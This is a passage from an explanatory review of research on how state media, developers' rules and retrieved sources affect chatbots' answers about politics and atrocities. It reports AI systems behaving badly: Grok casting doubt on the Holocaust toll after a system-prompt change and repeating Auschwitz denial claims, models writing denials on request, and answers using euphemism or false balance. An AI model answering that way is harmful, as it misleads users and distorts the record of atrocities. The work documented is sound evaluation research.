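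Together, the studies make it likely that state media affects commercial models, but they don't establish how much of the difference between languages it causes. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that the findings are not evidence that AI companies set out to please governments, or that governments controlled their media with chatbots in mind. The findings do give governments a new reason to try to influence chatbots through the media they control.

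### Who supplies the text

How much a government can influence a model in this way depends partly on who else publishes in the language. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the BorderLines test of disputed territories, measured this across much of the world in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They built a dataset called WorldStateMedia by extracting 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a large open collection of web pages that developers use for training. The dataset includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they used a monitoring project's ratings to separate outlets whose content a government controls from those with editorial independence.

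The last column of the table is the product of the other two, and gives the share of all text in each language that comes from controlled outlets.

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media pages | Controlled outlets, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
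| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Kazakh | 5.3% | 68.0% | 3.6% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% | 3.1% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.9% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% | 0.1% |

Russia and China publish a great deal of state media, but other text in their languages dilutes it. The collection has 699 million pages in Russian and only 3.3 million in Kazakh, so a few official outlets can supply a noticeable part of a model's Kazakh training text.

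WorldStateMedia identifies state media by web address, while Waight and colleagues searched for its wording wherever it appeared. This may explain why the Chinese figure differs so much from the 1.64% they found. The influence of state media in the other languages could therefore also be larger than the table suggests.

An outlet labeled "controlled" can still be accurate, and it may belong to a different country from the one where people speak its language. In 2025, for example, the monitoring project moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled.

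In English, state media made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of pages in each crawl (a collection of pages that software gathers from the web). Among those state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Under the monitoring project's 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%, so the reclassification of American outlets explains only part of the increase. Li and colleagues identify two abrupt changes. The number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled in 2016, and the number from independent outlets fell several-fold in 2024 because publishers had begun to block the crawlers that collect text for AI.

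Blocking can change the balance greatly without any new propaganda. Suppose a collection has 40 pages from independent outlets and 60 from controlled ones. If nine-tenths of the independent pages are blocked, controlled outlets supply 94% of what remains. Developers that license news archives may have a better mix, but those that depend on free web text will lose many of the outlets most likely to contradict an official account.

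Governments also differ in how much they publish for foreign readers. Li and colleagues compared Russian and Ukrainian state media using 215,984 English articles from controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. They sorted the facts in these articles into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 of which contained only facts from Russian outlets. Ukrainian outlets gave disproportionate attention to some topics, including the Holodomor. When outlets from both countries covered the same event, they sometimes chose different words for it. One Russian outlet wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian outlet wrote that Russia annexed it.

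### What a search can add

A model with search can also pick up a national narrative while answering. Li and colleagues tested this on the disputed territories in BorderLines with four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B. Before each answer, they gave the model related state media articles. In one version, a question about Crimea asked in Russian came with articles from Russian state media, and the same question asked in Ukrainian came with articles from Ukrainian state media. In the other, the articles came from the state media of all the countries claiming the territory. They ran both versions with English articles aimed at foreigners and with articles in the countries' own languages.

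They measured bias by comparing how often a model named the country that controls a territory:

Bias = (A − B) / B

A is the rate when the question is in the controlling country's language, and B is the rate when it is in a rival's. The early version of GPT-4 in the original BorderLines study would score about 22%. When Llama and Command-R read only the English articles of the country whose language the question used, their bias exceeded 100%, meaning A was more than twice B.

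English articles had a larger effect than articles in the country's own language. Li and colleagues suggest that articles for foreign readers may be more one-sided, and that models may adopt one-sided claims more readily in English. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Combining articles from all the claimants made answers less biased and more consistent across languages, for every model and both kinds of article, but it also produced the lowest accuracy. Overall, state media articles reduced accuracy in 8 of 16 comparisons, made little difference in 6 and improved it in 2, while Wikipedia articles improved it in 7 of 8.

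The comparison with Wikipedia is less damning than it looks, because the researchers defined accuracy as agreement with Wikipedia, and giving a model Wikipedia articles naturally helps it agree. A model that reads several governments' claims and is then uncertain who owns a territory may have learned something true about the dispute, but this test forces it to name one country and may mark it wrong. This problem affects the evidence on bias less, because a model that names a different country when the language changes is inconsistent whatever the right answer is. Li and colleagues have not yet repeated the experiment with recent models, which may weigh conflicting documents differently.

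### The developer's choices

Developers choose the training data, shape the assistant's behaviour in post-training and may restrict what it can discuss. If these choices affect its answers, models from different countries should answer the same question differently, even in the same language.

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* looked for such differences in 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. Each model described 3,991 political figures without any hint that the researchers were studying its judgements. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how positively the writer of each description seemed to view the person. American models answering in English were much more favourable than Chinese models answering in Chinese towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models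 were more favourable towards Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with some exceptions.

That comparison changes both the developer and the language. When the researchers averaged each region's models over all the languages, regional differences remained and broadly resembled the differences between the regions' main languages. This is evidence that the developer matters too. However, each model graded its own writing, so some of the differences may come from how the models interpret a text. Country of origin also didn't explain all the differences, since American models differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models for the domestic market differed from those for international users.

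In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) report similarly mixed results from March 2025, when they asked four models to rate leaders and countries from 1 to 5. The Chinese model DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin higher than the American and French models did. But it also rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi, rated Xi slightly below neutral on human rights, and gave Taiwan and Japan the highest ratings of all places surveyed. The French model, Mistral, didn't favour Macron more than the others did.

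Chang and colleagues distinguish bias in the data from guardrails, the rules that developers use to restrict a model's output. Ratings of Xi and China rose when the questions were in Chinese, and GPT-4o's ratings changed across languages in much the same way as DeepSeek's. Training text is a natural explanation for this shared pattern, since the two models come from different developers. DeepSeek also showed signs of a guardrail. The reasoning it wrote before its answer included a plan to acknowledge Xi's role in China's development "while avoiding commentary on domestic policies". Such reasoning does not reliably show a developer's instructions, because a model can also learn from examples to avoid a subject.

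The law can require some of these restrictions. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that damages the country's image or undermines national unity. An accurate answer about the past could easily conflict with these requirements. The rules cover services for the public in mainland China, so the same model may face different restrictions elsewhere.

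Other laws affect the text before a developer collects it. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) points out that since March 2022, Russian law has punished public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison. Russian writers therefore have a strong reason not to contradict the official account. The European Union has banned the distribution of several Russian state outlets, which reduces one source of propaganda. But its AI Act obliges developers to respect publishers' requests to keep their work out of training data. If independent outlets make more of these requests than state-controlled ones do, the law could increase the share of training text that comes from state-controlled outlets.

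### Should developers filter out propaganda?

Bergmanis and colleagues describe an unusually direct attempt to keep a national narrative out of a model. The Latvian company Tilde trained TildeOpen, an open model with 30 billion parameters, for 34 European languages. The developers removed pages from blacklisted web addresses in every language, including Russian outlets under EU sanctions, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text that was left. They then used a statistical method to sort the remaining Russian documents into 200 groups based on which words tend to occur together. They deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

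Bergmanis and colleagues argue that the amount of Russian text supporting a view on these subjects is weak evidence of how many people hold it, because the state punishes those who disagree. They also cite the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into models' training data than to reach human readers. An audit of ten chatbots found that they repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses. The Llama experiment on Chinese media also supports filtering, since a few thousand documents were enough to change a model's answers.

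But deleting a whole topic removes good evidence along with propaganda. The filter selected groups of documents by subject without checking each one's accuracy, so it could have removed survivors' memoirs, archival research and work by dissenting Russian historians. State-controlled text can also be valuable evidence. James Mace reconstructed the famine of 1932–33 partly from Soviet newspapers, which a filter against state media would have excluded. A model trained without official accounts may also be worse at recognising them when users repeat them.

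Filtering by web address is more precise, but it misses copies on other sites. Only about an eighth of the state-coordinated Chinese documents in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have left most of the material in the dataset.

Tilde's special treatment of Russian is also open to challenge. Bergmanis and colleagues justify it by arguing that people can express a range of views in the countries where the other languages are spoken. But TildeOpen also covers Turkish, Serbian and Hungarian, and controlled outlets supply more than 90% of the state media pages in each of these languages in WorldStateMedia. Independent publishers in those countries may still provide a range of views, but the contrast with Russian is less sharp than Bergmanis and colleagues suggest. Filtering for one country's narrative can also leave its neighbours' narratives untouched.

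Nobody knows whether the filter improved TildeOpen's answers. Its developers did not test the model's political bias or its fairness across languages, and training a second version without the filter would have cost too much. They acknowledge that the model may still produce Russian propaganda, and that strict filtering may have removed social and cultural nuance. A cheaper test would be to continue training two copies of a small model on Russian text, one with the deleted topics and one without, then ask both about the same historical events. For now, there is a much stronger case for removing a network of sites built to spread false stories than for removing Russian writing about history.

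### From present politics to the past

Most of this research measures how favourably a model describes a government, which is different from how accurately it describes the past. An assistant could praise a country's leaders and still give an accurate death toll for a famine under their predecessors.

A favourable attitude may affect factual answers. In a second test, Chang and colleagues told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourably to view a leader, then asked how far they agreed with false stories about that person. The more favourable the assigned view, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as the story that Putin knelt before Xi in Moscow. But these attitudes came from instructions, so attitudes that come from training may work differently.

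Some of the evidence already concerns history. The 3,991 political figures include people who died as early as 1920, and Chinese models described Soviet leaders, among others, more favourably. Many territorial disputes also rest on rival accounts of the past. The mechanism doesn't depend on an event's date, since a model learns from repeated text about 1933 the same way it learns from repeated text about last year.

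The balance of sources may be quite different for well-studied historical events, though. News dominates what people write about a current leader, while writing about these events also includes decades of scholarship, court records and encyclopedia articles. The 24% match rate for documents on Party plenums therefore can't be applied to documents about the Second World War, for example. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tests models on past events, pairing a factual account of each event with a revisionist one.

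State media probably influences answers most when few outsiders have studied the event and official outlets supply much of the text in the language. In Turkmen, for example, 8.3% of pages come from state media, most of them from controlled outlets. A model asked in Turkmen about a local event of the 1930s may have little to draw on besides an official account, and its confidence may reflect how often that account appears rather than how good the evidence is.

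## Settled events that states or movements deny

Some official accounts deny events that no serious historian doubts. An assistant that has learned to be cautious about controversial subjects may be underconfident about these events. Suppose it gives each of 100 well-documented atrocities a 60% chance of having happened, and all of them did. Its confidence is 40 percentage points too low, and its Brier score is 0.16, compared with 0.0001 if it had said 99%. Assistants rarely state such a number, though, and are more likely to call the event "controversial", leave out who was responsible, or describe the denial as another point of view.

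### HistoricalMisinfo

The broadest test of this error is HistoricalMisinfo, the dataset that *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* introduced. It covers 500 events from 45 countries and regions, almost all from the 20th and 21st centuries. Each event has a factual account, based on mainstream scholarship, and a revisionist one that a government or movement has promoted. In 1957, for example, a tank of radioactive waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals, and Soviet officials either kept silent or called it a small industrial accident. (Historians also use "revisionist" for honest reinterpretation, but here it means distortion.)

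The researchers used a language model to write 11 kinds of request about each event, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label, a fact check and a commemorative speech. Five models answered all 5,500 requests. Three other models compared each answer with both accounts and decided by majority vote whether it matched the factual one. The table gives the share of answers that did not match the factual account.

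| Model | Majority vote | Most lenient judge | Strictest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 8.3% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 11.2% | 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 18.5% | 33.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 28.5% | 39.1% |

The models rarely denied these events outright. The judges found that 0.8% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures and 4.2% of Mistral's fully endorsed the revisionist account. That is about 1 in every 1,000 of all answers from GPT-4.1-mini and 13 in every 1,000 from Mistral.

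Omission, euphemism and false balance together made up between 71.5% and 86.3% of each model's failures. An answer might call a genocide "population displacement during conflict" or a state-organised famine "agricultural difficulties". GPT-4.1-mini mostly failed in this way, while Grok-3-mini more often gave the two accounts equal weight.

Researchers can measure omission by giving a model a fixed set of facts, as *JANUS* (2026) does in a test of how models report evidence for decisions. *JANUS* gives each model three favourable and three unfavourable facts and checks how its report changes when it also receives an institution's goal. To distinguish omitting a fact from not knowing it, a similar test for history could give a model ten established facts about a massacre and record which ones it includes in a museum label.

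False balance comes from journalists' respectable habit of presenting both sides. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) points out that this habit suits opinions and interpretations but not verifiable facts. It also cites research in which a false position swayed audiences even when a fact check accompanied it. An assistant therefore has a reason not to bring up a denial the user hasn't mentioned, but a user who has already encountered the denial needs to hear why it is wrong.

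Failure rates also varied with the format requested. They were highest for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and lowest for fact checks, structured data records and textbook chapters. A post of 280 characters leaves little room to say who did what to whom, and a commemorative speech calls for a solemn tone more than analysis. The test's design partly explains the high rate for debate arguments, because the request requires a paragraph on each side and the judges fail any answer that doesn't end up favouring the factual account.

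Among the seven countries with at least 30 events, the failure rate was lowest for Germany (11.4%) and for Russia and the Soviet Union (12.2%), and highest for Guinea (38.4%). The researchers suggest that models do better where documentation is plentiful and historians have publicly rebutted the official version. This would fit the evidence that state media has the most influence in languages with little other material.

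### Problems with the benchmark

Some of the failures are ignorance rather than denial. One request was for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, without naming Kyshtym. The model invented a dam that burst and swept away villages, rather than repeating the Soviet cover story.

No professional historian took part. The researchers wrote the reference accounts themselves, mostly from English-language or Western scholarship, and one sample entry is titled "Guinea's 1960 'Cultural Revolution'" although its text dates the event to 1968. To check the judges, five graduate students in language technology marked 30 answers, and the judges' majority agreed with the students' majority about 86% of the time. This suggests that the judges read the answers much as educated non-specialists would, but it doesn't show that the accounts are accurate. The three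 judges gave the same grade only 59% of the time, so the split between omission and false balance is approximate. Two judges ranked GPT-4.1-mini ahead of Qwen3-32B, and the third reversed the order.

The sample is lopsided, with seven countries supplying 84% of the events. The researchers left out Turkey because they already had examples of genocide denial, so the dataset lacks the Turkish state's denial of the Armenian genocide, one of the best-known cases. *Echoes of Power* (2025) asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek who caused that genocide, and both plainly named the Ottoman government. But the question used the word "genocide", so it didn't test whether the models would use it unprompted. The five models in HistoricalMisinfo were mid-sized and are now dated, and today's leading assistants may do much better.

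The scoring rules are the most serious problem for anyone interested in calibration. An answer could fail even if the judges graded it "mostly factual", which meant it admitted the core facts but hedged mildly or contained small errors. Such answers made up 24.8% of Qwen3-32B's failures, and without them its failure rate would drop from 13.9% to 10.4%. A historian may want mild hedging where the evidence is uncertain.

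The rules on numbers are also lopsided. They let judges fail an answer for minimising the death toll, but not for giving a higher one than the reference account. An assistant that put deaths in the Ukrainian famine at ten million could pass, although demographers reject that figure, while one that gave 2.6 million, the low end of published estimates, would be more likely to fail. The rules do accept different valid estimates and debated causes. Still, a developer who used these scores as a training reward would teach models that they can exaggerate death tolls without penalty.

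### Writing the denial on request

When users asked for the revisionist version, all five models usually wrote it. The researchers call this a systemic failure, but writing something on request does not always misinform the person who asked. A teacher who wants a mock Soviet press release about Kyshtym, for a class to compare with the evidence, knows that it is false. The assistant asserts nothing by writing it, so the release does not show whether the assistant is well calibrated.

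A request to defend a denial can produce misinformation in two ways. The text may reach people who never saw the instructions, as social media posts usually do, or the user may sincerely believe the denial and take the assistant's fluent defence as confirmation. HistoricalMisinfo combines all these cases in a single rate. A more informative test would separate labelled arguments, text meant for the public, and sincere questions that assume something false. Developers' written rules should determine when an assistant refuses.

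*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models on settled science and found that none moved towards false balance when users expressed doubt. The Llama model asserted a scientific consensus nearly three times as often in response to doubt. That is safer than giving in, but the evidence hadn't changed, so the stated certainty shouldn't have changed either. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with history, where users' doubts may be about their own country.

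### Deniers' claims in several languages

Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, tested models on claims that deniers make about four events: the Ukrainian famine, the Holocaust, the 1994 genocide of the Tutsi in Rwanda, and the mass killing in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled from 1975 to 1979. Specialists wrote nine yes-or-no questions on each event. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered them in English and one other language, and 37 of the 370 answers were wrong.

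Almost half of the errors were in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. The models got 18 of 55 answers wrong in Khmer but only 2 of 45 when the questions about Cambodia were in English. Some of the Khmer answers repeated nationalist claims, such as that the Vietnamese had carried out the genocide. Others came from Mixtral, which could barely handle the language and answered one question with "Angkor Wat", the name of a temple. The models made only two errors about the famine and five about the Holocaust.

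Scoring only yes or no answers can count caution as denial and overconfidence as accuracy. Every model, in both languages, agreed that "genocide" accurately describes the Ukrainian famine, and the answer key counts this as correct although specialists disagree. When asked in German whether the estimate of 80,000 deaths at the Nazi camp of Majdanek was exaggerated, Gemini replied that it was slightly too high and gave 78,000, the figure that the historian Tomasz Kranz reached in 2005. The key counts this answer as wrong. The key also gives "no" as the correct answer to whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia. This may be a misprint, since Ulloa and colleagues report that a tribunal found that the Khmer Rouge did.

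Older chatbots did much worse. In *High-Risk Memories?*, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) report on 666 answers about wartime atrocities in Ukraine, collected in September 2023 in English, Ukrainian and Russian from ChatGPT and the forerunners of Gemini and Copilot. The best combination of chatbot and language was fully accurate about half the time, and the worst about 30% or less. The chatbots made more errors about lesser-known massacres than on general questions about the Holocaust. The Nazis killed about 33,000 Jews at Babyn Yar, a ravine in Kyiv, in September 1941. ChatGPT gave a range of 30,000 to 60,000, which contains the right number but makes the model's poor recall look like a gap in the historical record.

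*Stochastic lies* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested three chatbots in October 2023 on Russian disinformation about the war in Ukraine. The researchers asked each chatbot 28 questions four times. Between 27% and 44% of the answers differed at least partly from what specialists considered accurate. Fewer than half of the answers mentioned the Russian government's position, but 7% to 40% of those that did, depending on the chatbot, failed to rebut its false claims. Google's Bard treated the accusation that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas as open to debate, while the other two rejected it. A chatbot could also answer the same question accurately one time and falsely the next.

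Some mismatches were not disinformation. The specialists estimated 120,000 to 240,000 Russian military deaths, and the chatbots' figures ran from 34,000 to 300,000. Nobody had a firm count, so it was reasonable to give a wide range but not a single confident number.

More recent models also soften their answers in some languages. In March 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 eight questions about antisemitism and the Iran war. ADL's *Lost in Translation* reports that all four rejected antisemitic claims less clearly in Persian than in English. One of Gemini's English answers stated that the Iranian government systematically spreads antisemitism. A Persian answer to the same question said only that many observers find the line between criticism of Israel and antisemitic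 tropes "sometimes blurred". ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links to sources in its English answers and none in Persian, which made the Persian answers harder to check.

These questions concern prejudice and current politics, so they are only indirect evidence about denial of past events. The researchers mostly compared English answers with machine translations of the Persian ones, which could exaggerate or hide differences in tone. ADL reports a total of 800 answers, but eight questions asked ten times of four models in two languages would make 640. The examples show that the softening happens, but they don't establish how often.

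### Grok and the Holocaust death toll

In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, expressed the kind of doubt about the Holocaust that deniers try to create. It gave the accepted figure of about six million Jewish victims, then said it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence" because numbers can be manipulated for political ends. It added that the scale of the tragedy was undeniable, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. The answer falsely implied that primary evidence was lacking, though its wording sounded like a careful historian's.

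On 15 May xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before each conversation. The company said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Around the same time, Grok had been inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about subjects such as baseball. The claim that the change also caused the Holocaust answer came from Grok's own posts, which attributed it to "a rogue employee's action", according to The Independent. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not confirmed the link as of 19 May. The explanation is plausible, but a chatbot generates an account of its own failure as it does any other text, without investigating the cause.

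Grok-3-mini had the lowest failure rate of the five models in HistoricalMisinfo, and the chatbot on X was then using Grok 3. A developer's instructions can therefore undo behaviour that looks sound when researchers test a model without those instructions.

Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* reports that Grok's correction accepted the figure of six million deaths but added that "some debate exists on exact numbers". Historians do refine such figures, but Grok did not indicate how small the differences are, so a reader could take the remark as support for the doubt that Grok had just withdrawn.

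### Signs of organised denial

Six months later Grok went further. In a French reply under a post by a convicted Holocaust denier, it claimed that the plans of the Auschwitz crematoria showed facilities for disinfection with the pesticide Zyklon B, and that the cyanide traces were too small for repeated gassings. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) set out the evidence against these claims in *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz*. The case illustrates several practical signs of denial.

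Deniers tend to pick one piece of evidence and leave the rest unexplained. The Auschwitz museum cites tens of thousands of witness accounts, and building plans that show undressing rooms, ventilation and openings for Zyklon B. The SS also kept an inventory of every disinfection room in the camp, and the gas chambers are not on it. Anyone who relies on cyanide traces to deny the gassings would have to explain all of this. By contrast, Davies and Wheatcroft reject the view that Stalin set out to starve Ukraine's peasants, but they accept the deaths and try to explain the same documents as their opponents.

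Deniers also keep using arguments after the evidence for them has been discredited. The cyanide claim comes largely from the Leuchter Report, whose author falsely presented himself as an engineer and took flawed samples from the ruins. The manager of the laboratory that tested the samples later said the method made the results effectively meaningless.

A person can argue for a lower death toll without denying the event. Specialists, for example, reject the figure of four million deaths at Auschwitz as too high. A more useful test is whether the person proposing a lower figure shows how they reached it and would accept a higher one if new records supported it.

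Another sign of denial is an explanation of the consensus that no evidence could overturn. Grok attributed the accepted account of the Holocaust to laws against questioning it, one-sided education and a cultural taboo. At least 14 EU countries do criminalize Holocaust denial, but the camp's own documents predate those laws. Claims of suppression are sometimes true, as they were for the Soviet famine, but a credible claim specifies what someone is hiding and what evidence would emerge if they stopped.

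When a state controls what people publish, counting publications won't reveal that it is denying an event. A better guide is agreement among specialists who work in different countries and can disagree without risking prison.

Denial can also rest on a true claim. For example, the camp authorities at Auschwitz used Zyklon B to disinfect clothing as well as to kill people. The international tribunal for Rwanda convicted Théoneste Bagosora, whom many consider the mastermind of the genocide, of genocide but not of conspiracy to commit it. Some people cite this as proof that nobody planned the killing. Most of the models that Ulloa and colleagues tested wrongly answered that the tribunal had convicted him of conspiracy. That error favours the accepted account, but it also gives deniers an easy correction to make. A better answer would report both outcomes.

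## Handling sources that disagree

An assistant's web search may return both an accurate account of an event and a denial that it happened. The results may also contradict what the model learned in training. To answer well, the assistant has to notice the disagreement, work out why the sources differ, and judge how far to trust each one. Then it has to choose between them or report the disagreement.

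### Why sources disagree

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues argue in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (2025) that the right response depends on why the sources disagree. Their benchmark, CONFLICTS, contains 458 questions with the web pages Google Search returned for them, about nine per question. Two annotators independently assigned each question one of five types and then settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result.

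| Type | Questions | Example | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Summarise the different views neutrally |
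| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Prefer the newest information |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Disregard the false source |

Answers are complementary if one person could accept all of them at once. Cattan and colleagues classify a lack of consensus among historians as a case of conflicting opinions or research.

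Researchers gave several models questions and source pages with an ordinary prompt, then had a language model judge whether each answer handled the type of disagreement as required. Between 59% and 68% of the answers did. When a question had a single correct answer, 87% to 92% of the responses included it, so the models usually found the right information but often handled the disagreement badly. Telling the models the correct type of disagreement raised the share of suitable answers by an average of 24 percentage points, while having them predict the type first raised it by 9. The best model identified the type correctly 65.3% of the time.

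Questions on which sources held conflicting opinions were the hardest type. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode handled only 36.2% of them suitably. Its faulty answers were overconfident, giving only one view or leaning heavily towards it. When the sources agreed, its faulty answers often showed too little confidence by expressing doubt or mentioning other possible answers.

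These failures may be less common than the scores suggest. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the experiment on 406 of the questions. Their judge approved 87.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to the ordinary prompt. Cattan and colleagues had used the same model as a judge, with different instructions, and it approved 65.7%. When Gemini first predicted the type of conflict, the new judge's approval rate rose to 91.6%, but a second judge found no benefit. Giving Gemini the correct type helped, according to both judges.

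Newer models are only somewhat better at identifying the type of conflict. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 70.0% of the time and cost $3.65 per thousand questions. Khatri and colleagues also tested 11 decision models, which assign probabilities to a fixed list of options instead of writing text. These were right 50.0% to 67.0% of the time and cost at most 41 cents per thousand questions. For eight of them, sending Gemini the quarter of questions with the least certain answers gave accuracy statistically indistinguishable from Gemini's own, at 25% to 37% of the cost. An assistant could therefore afford to check every search for conflicts, but it would still get the type wrong about three times in ten.

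CONFLICTS has too few cases of misinformation to show whether models can recognise it. Khatri and colleagues therefore took 96 questions on which the sources agreed and rewrote one page for each so that it gave a wrong answer. Gemini labelled 52% of these cases as misinformation, and the decision models labelled between 7% and 67%. This test is easier than recognising misinformation in much of contested history, where many pages may repeat the same false claim.

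Shuffling the search results also changed the type that the decision models chose for 5% to 42% of the questions, depending on the model.

### Deciding which source to trust

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out all of these steps. It retrieves five documents and uses a small classifier to check each of the ten pairs for contradictions. When the classifier is unsure, a language model checks the pair instead. Together they classified 90.8% of pairs correctly and cost 62% less than using the language model for every pair.

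When two documents disagree about a fact, ConflictRAG uses a language model to score each document for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. It then ranks the documents, giving more weight to the criteria on which they differ most. If the facts have changed over time, it gives priority to the newest document, and if the documents express different opinions, it reports all the opinions.

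Across 200 factual conflicts, this weighting matched human annotators' choice of source 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when a language model chose directly. On three question-answering tests, the whole system was 5.3 to 6.1 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method. Wang and colleagues estimate that the gain is at least 3.1 to 3.7 points after allowing for the judge's possible preference for the system's answer format.

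Authority and recency carried the most weight, which could be a problem for history. In the early 1930s the Soviet government was the most authoritative source on Soviet harvests, and it inflated the figures. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring documents for consistency could favour a mistaken majority. Dropping that criterion lowered the accuracy of source selection by only 2.1%, so a system for contested history could probably do without it.

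Ordinary models also tend to favor official sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, places and events, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. That order makes sense for a date of birth, but not for a massacre that the government denies. Even when "can't be answered" was an option, eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, although both claims were equally plausible.

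An assistant also needs a way to decide when a retrieved page should overrule what the model learned in training. ConflictRAG compares the model's answers with and without the retrieved documents, and follows the documents if the two answers differ. A model that learned an accurate account of an event could therefore give a false one after retrieving a page of propaganda.

In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a more selective method called transparent conflict resolution. Before the model writes, the method gives it estimates of whether a page is relevant to the question, whether the two are factually consistent, and whether the model can answer from memory. Compared with ordinary prompting, this reduced the rate at which misleading pages overrode the model's own knowledge by 29.3 percentage points. It also raised the rate at which retrieved text filled gaps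 in that knowledge by 21.4 points.

Those tests used questions with known answers. For contested history, a model's ability to answer from memory may be a poor guide to whether its memory is right. A model that has read one government's account thousands of times could repeat it from memory whether or not it was true.

### Why counting sources misleads

Suppose the evidence gives even odds that an official signed an order. A witness then reports seeing the signature, and this kind of witness is three times as likely to report it if it happened as if it did not. The report triples the odds, from 1:1 to 3:1, which is a probability of 75%. If two more witnesses report the same thing and their errors are unrelated, each triples the odds again:

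1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so the probability is 27 / 28 = 96%

If the second and third reports are copies of the first, they add no evidence and the probability stays at 75%. An assistant that treats ten copies as ten independent reports would be more than 99.99% sure.

Many historical sources are partly dependent on each other. Two memoirists may have talked to each other, or two demographers may have used the same census. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) models this by having each source produce several imperfect reports. The model gives the following results for the three witnesses.

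| How the three reports are related | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27:1 | 96% |
| Partly dependent (a correlation of 0.3 in whether they are right) | about 6:1 | 86% |
| Copies of one report | 3:1 | 75% |

Telling a model to count each source only once can make it discard real evidence. Shao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol this instruction when reports with the same source label erred independently. Both models followed it almost perfectly, and their probabilities moved further from the correct ones.

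Repetition often sways models. Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred a government source to a social media user, but this preference reversed when the prompt repeated the claim from the same user. When the prompt instead gave the claim once and attributed it to two users, the models mostly kept their original preference. This suggests that they respond more to repeated text than to the number of sources. The researchers removed up to 79% of the effect by retraining a small model to ignore repetition and adding a prompt about credibility.

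*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested the same weakness with news reports containing false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, another small model, the share rose from 21% to 90%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of claims after one report and 76% after three copies of it, a difference that could be due to chance. But it accepted every claim when the three reports used different wording. When a note explained that the copies were reprints of one story, it accepted none of the claims, and it also rejected true claims. Three reprints should count as much as one report, so the note made the model discount the evidence too much.

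*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the tested models seem sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources.

### Can software detect copying?

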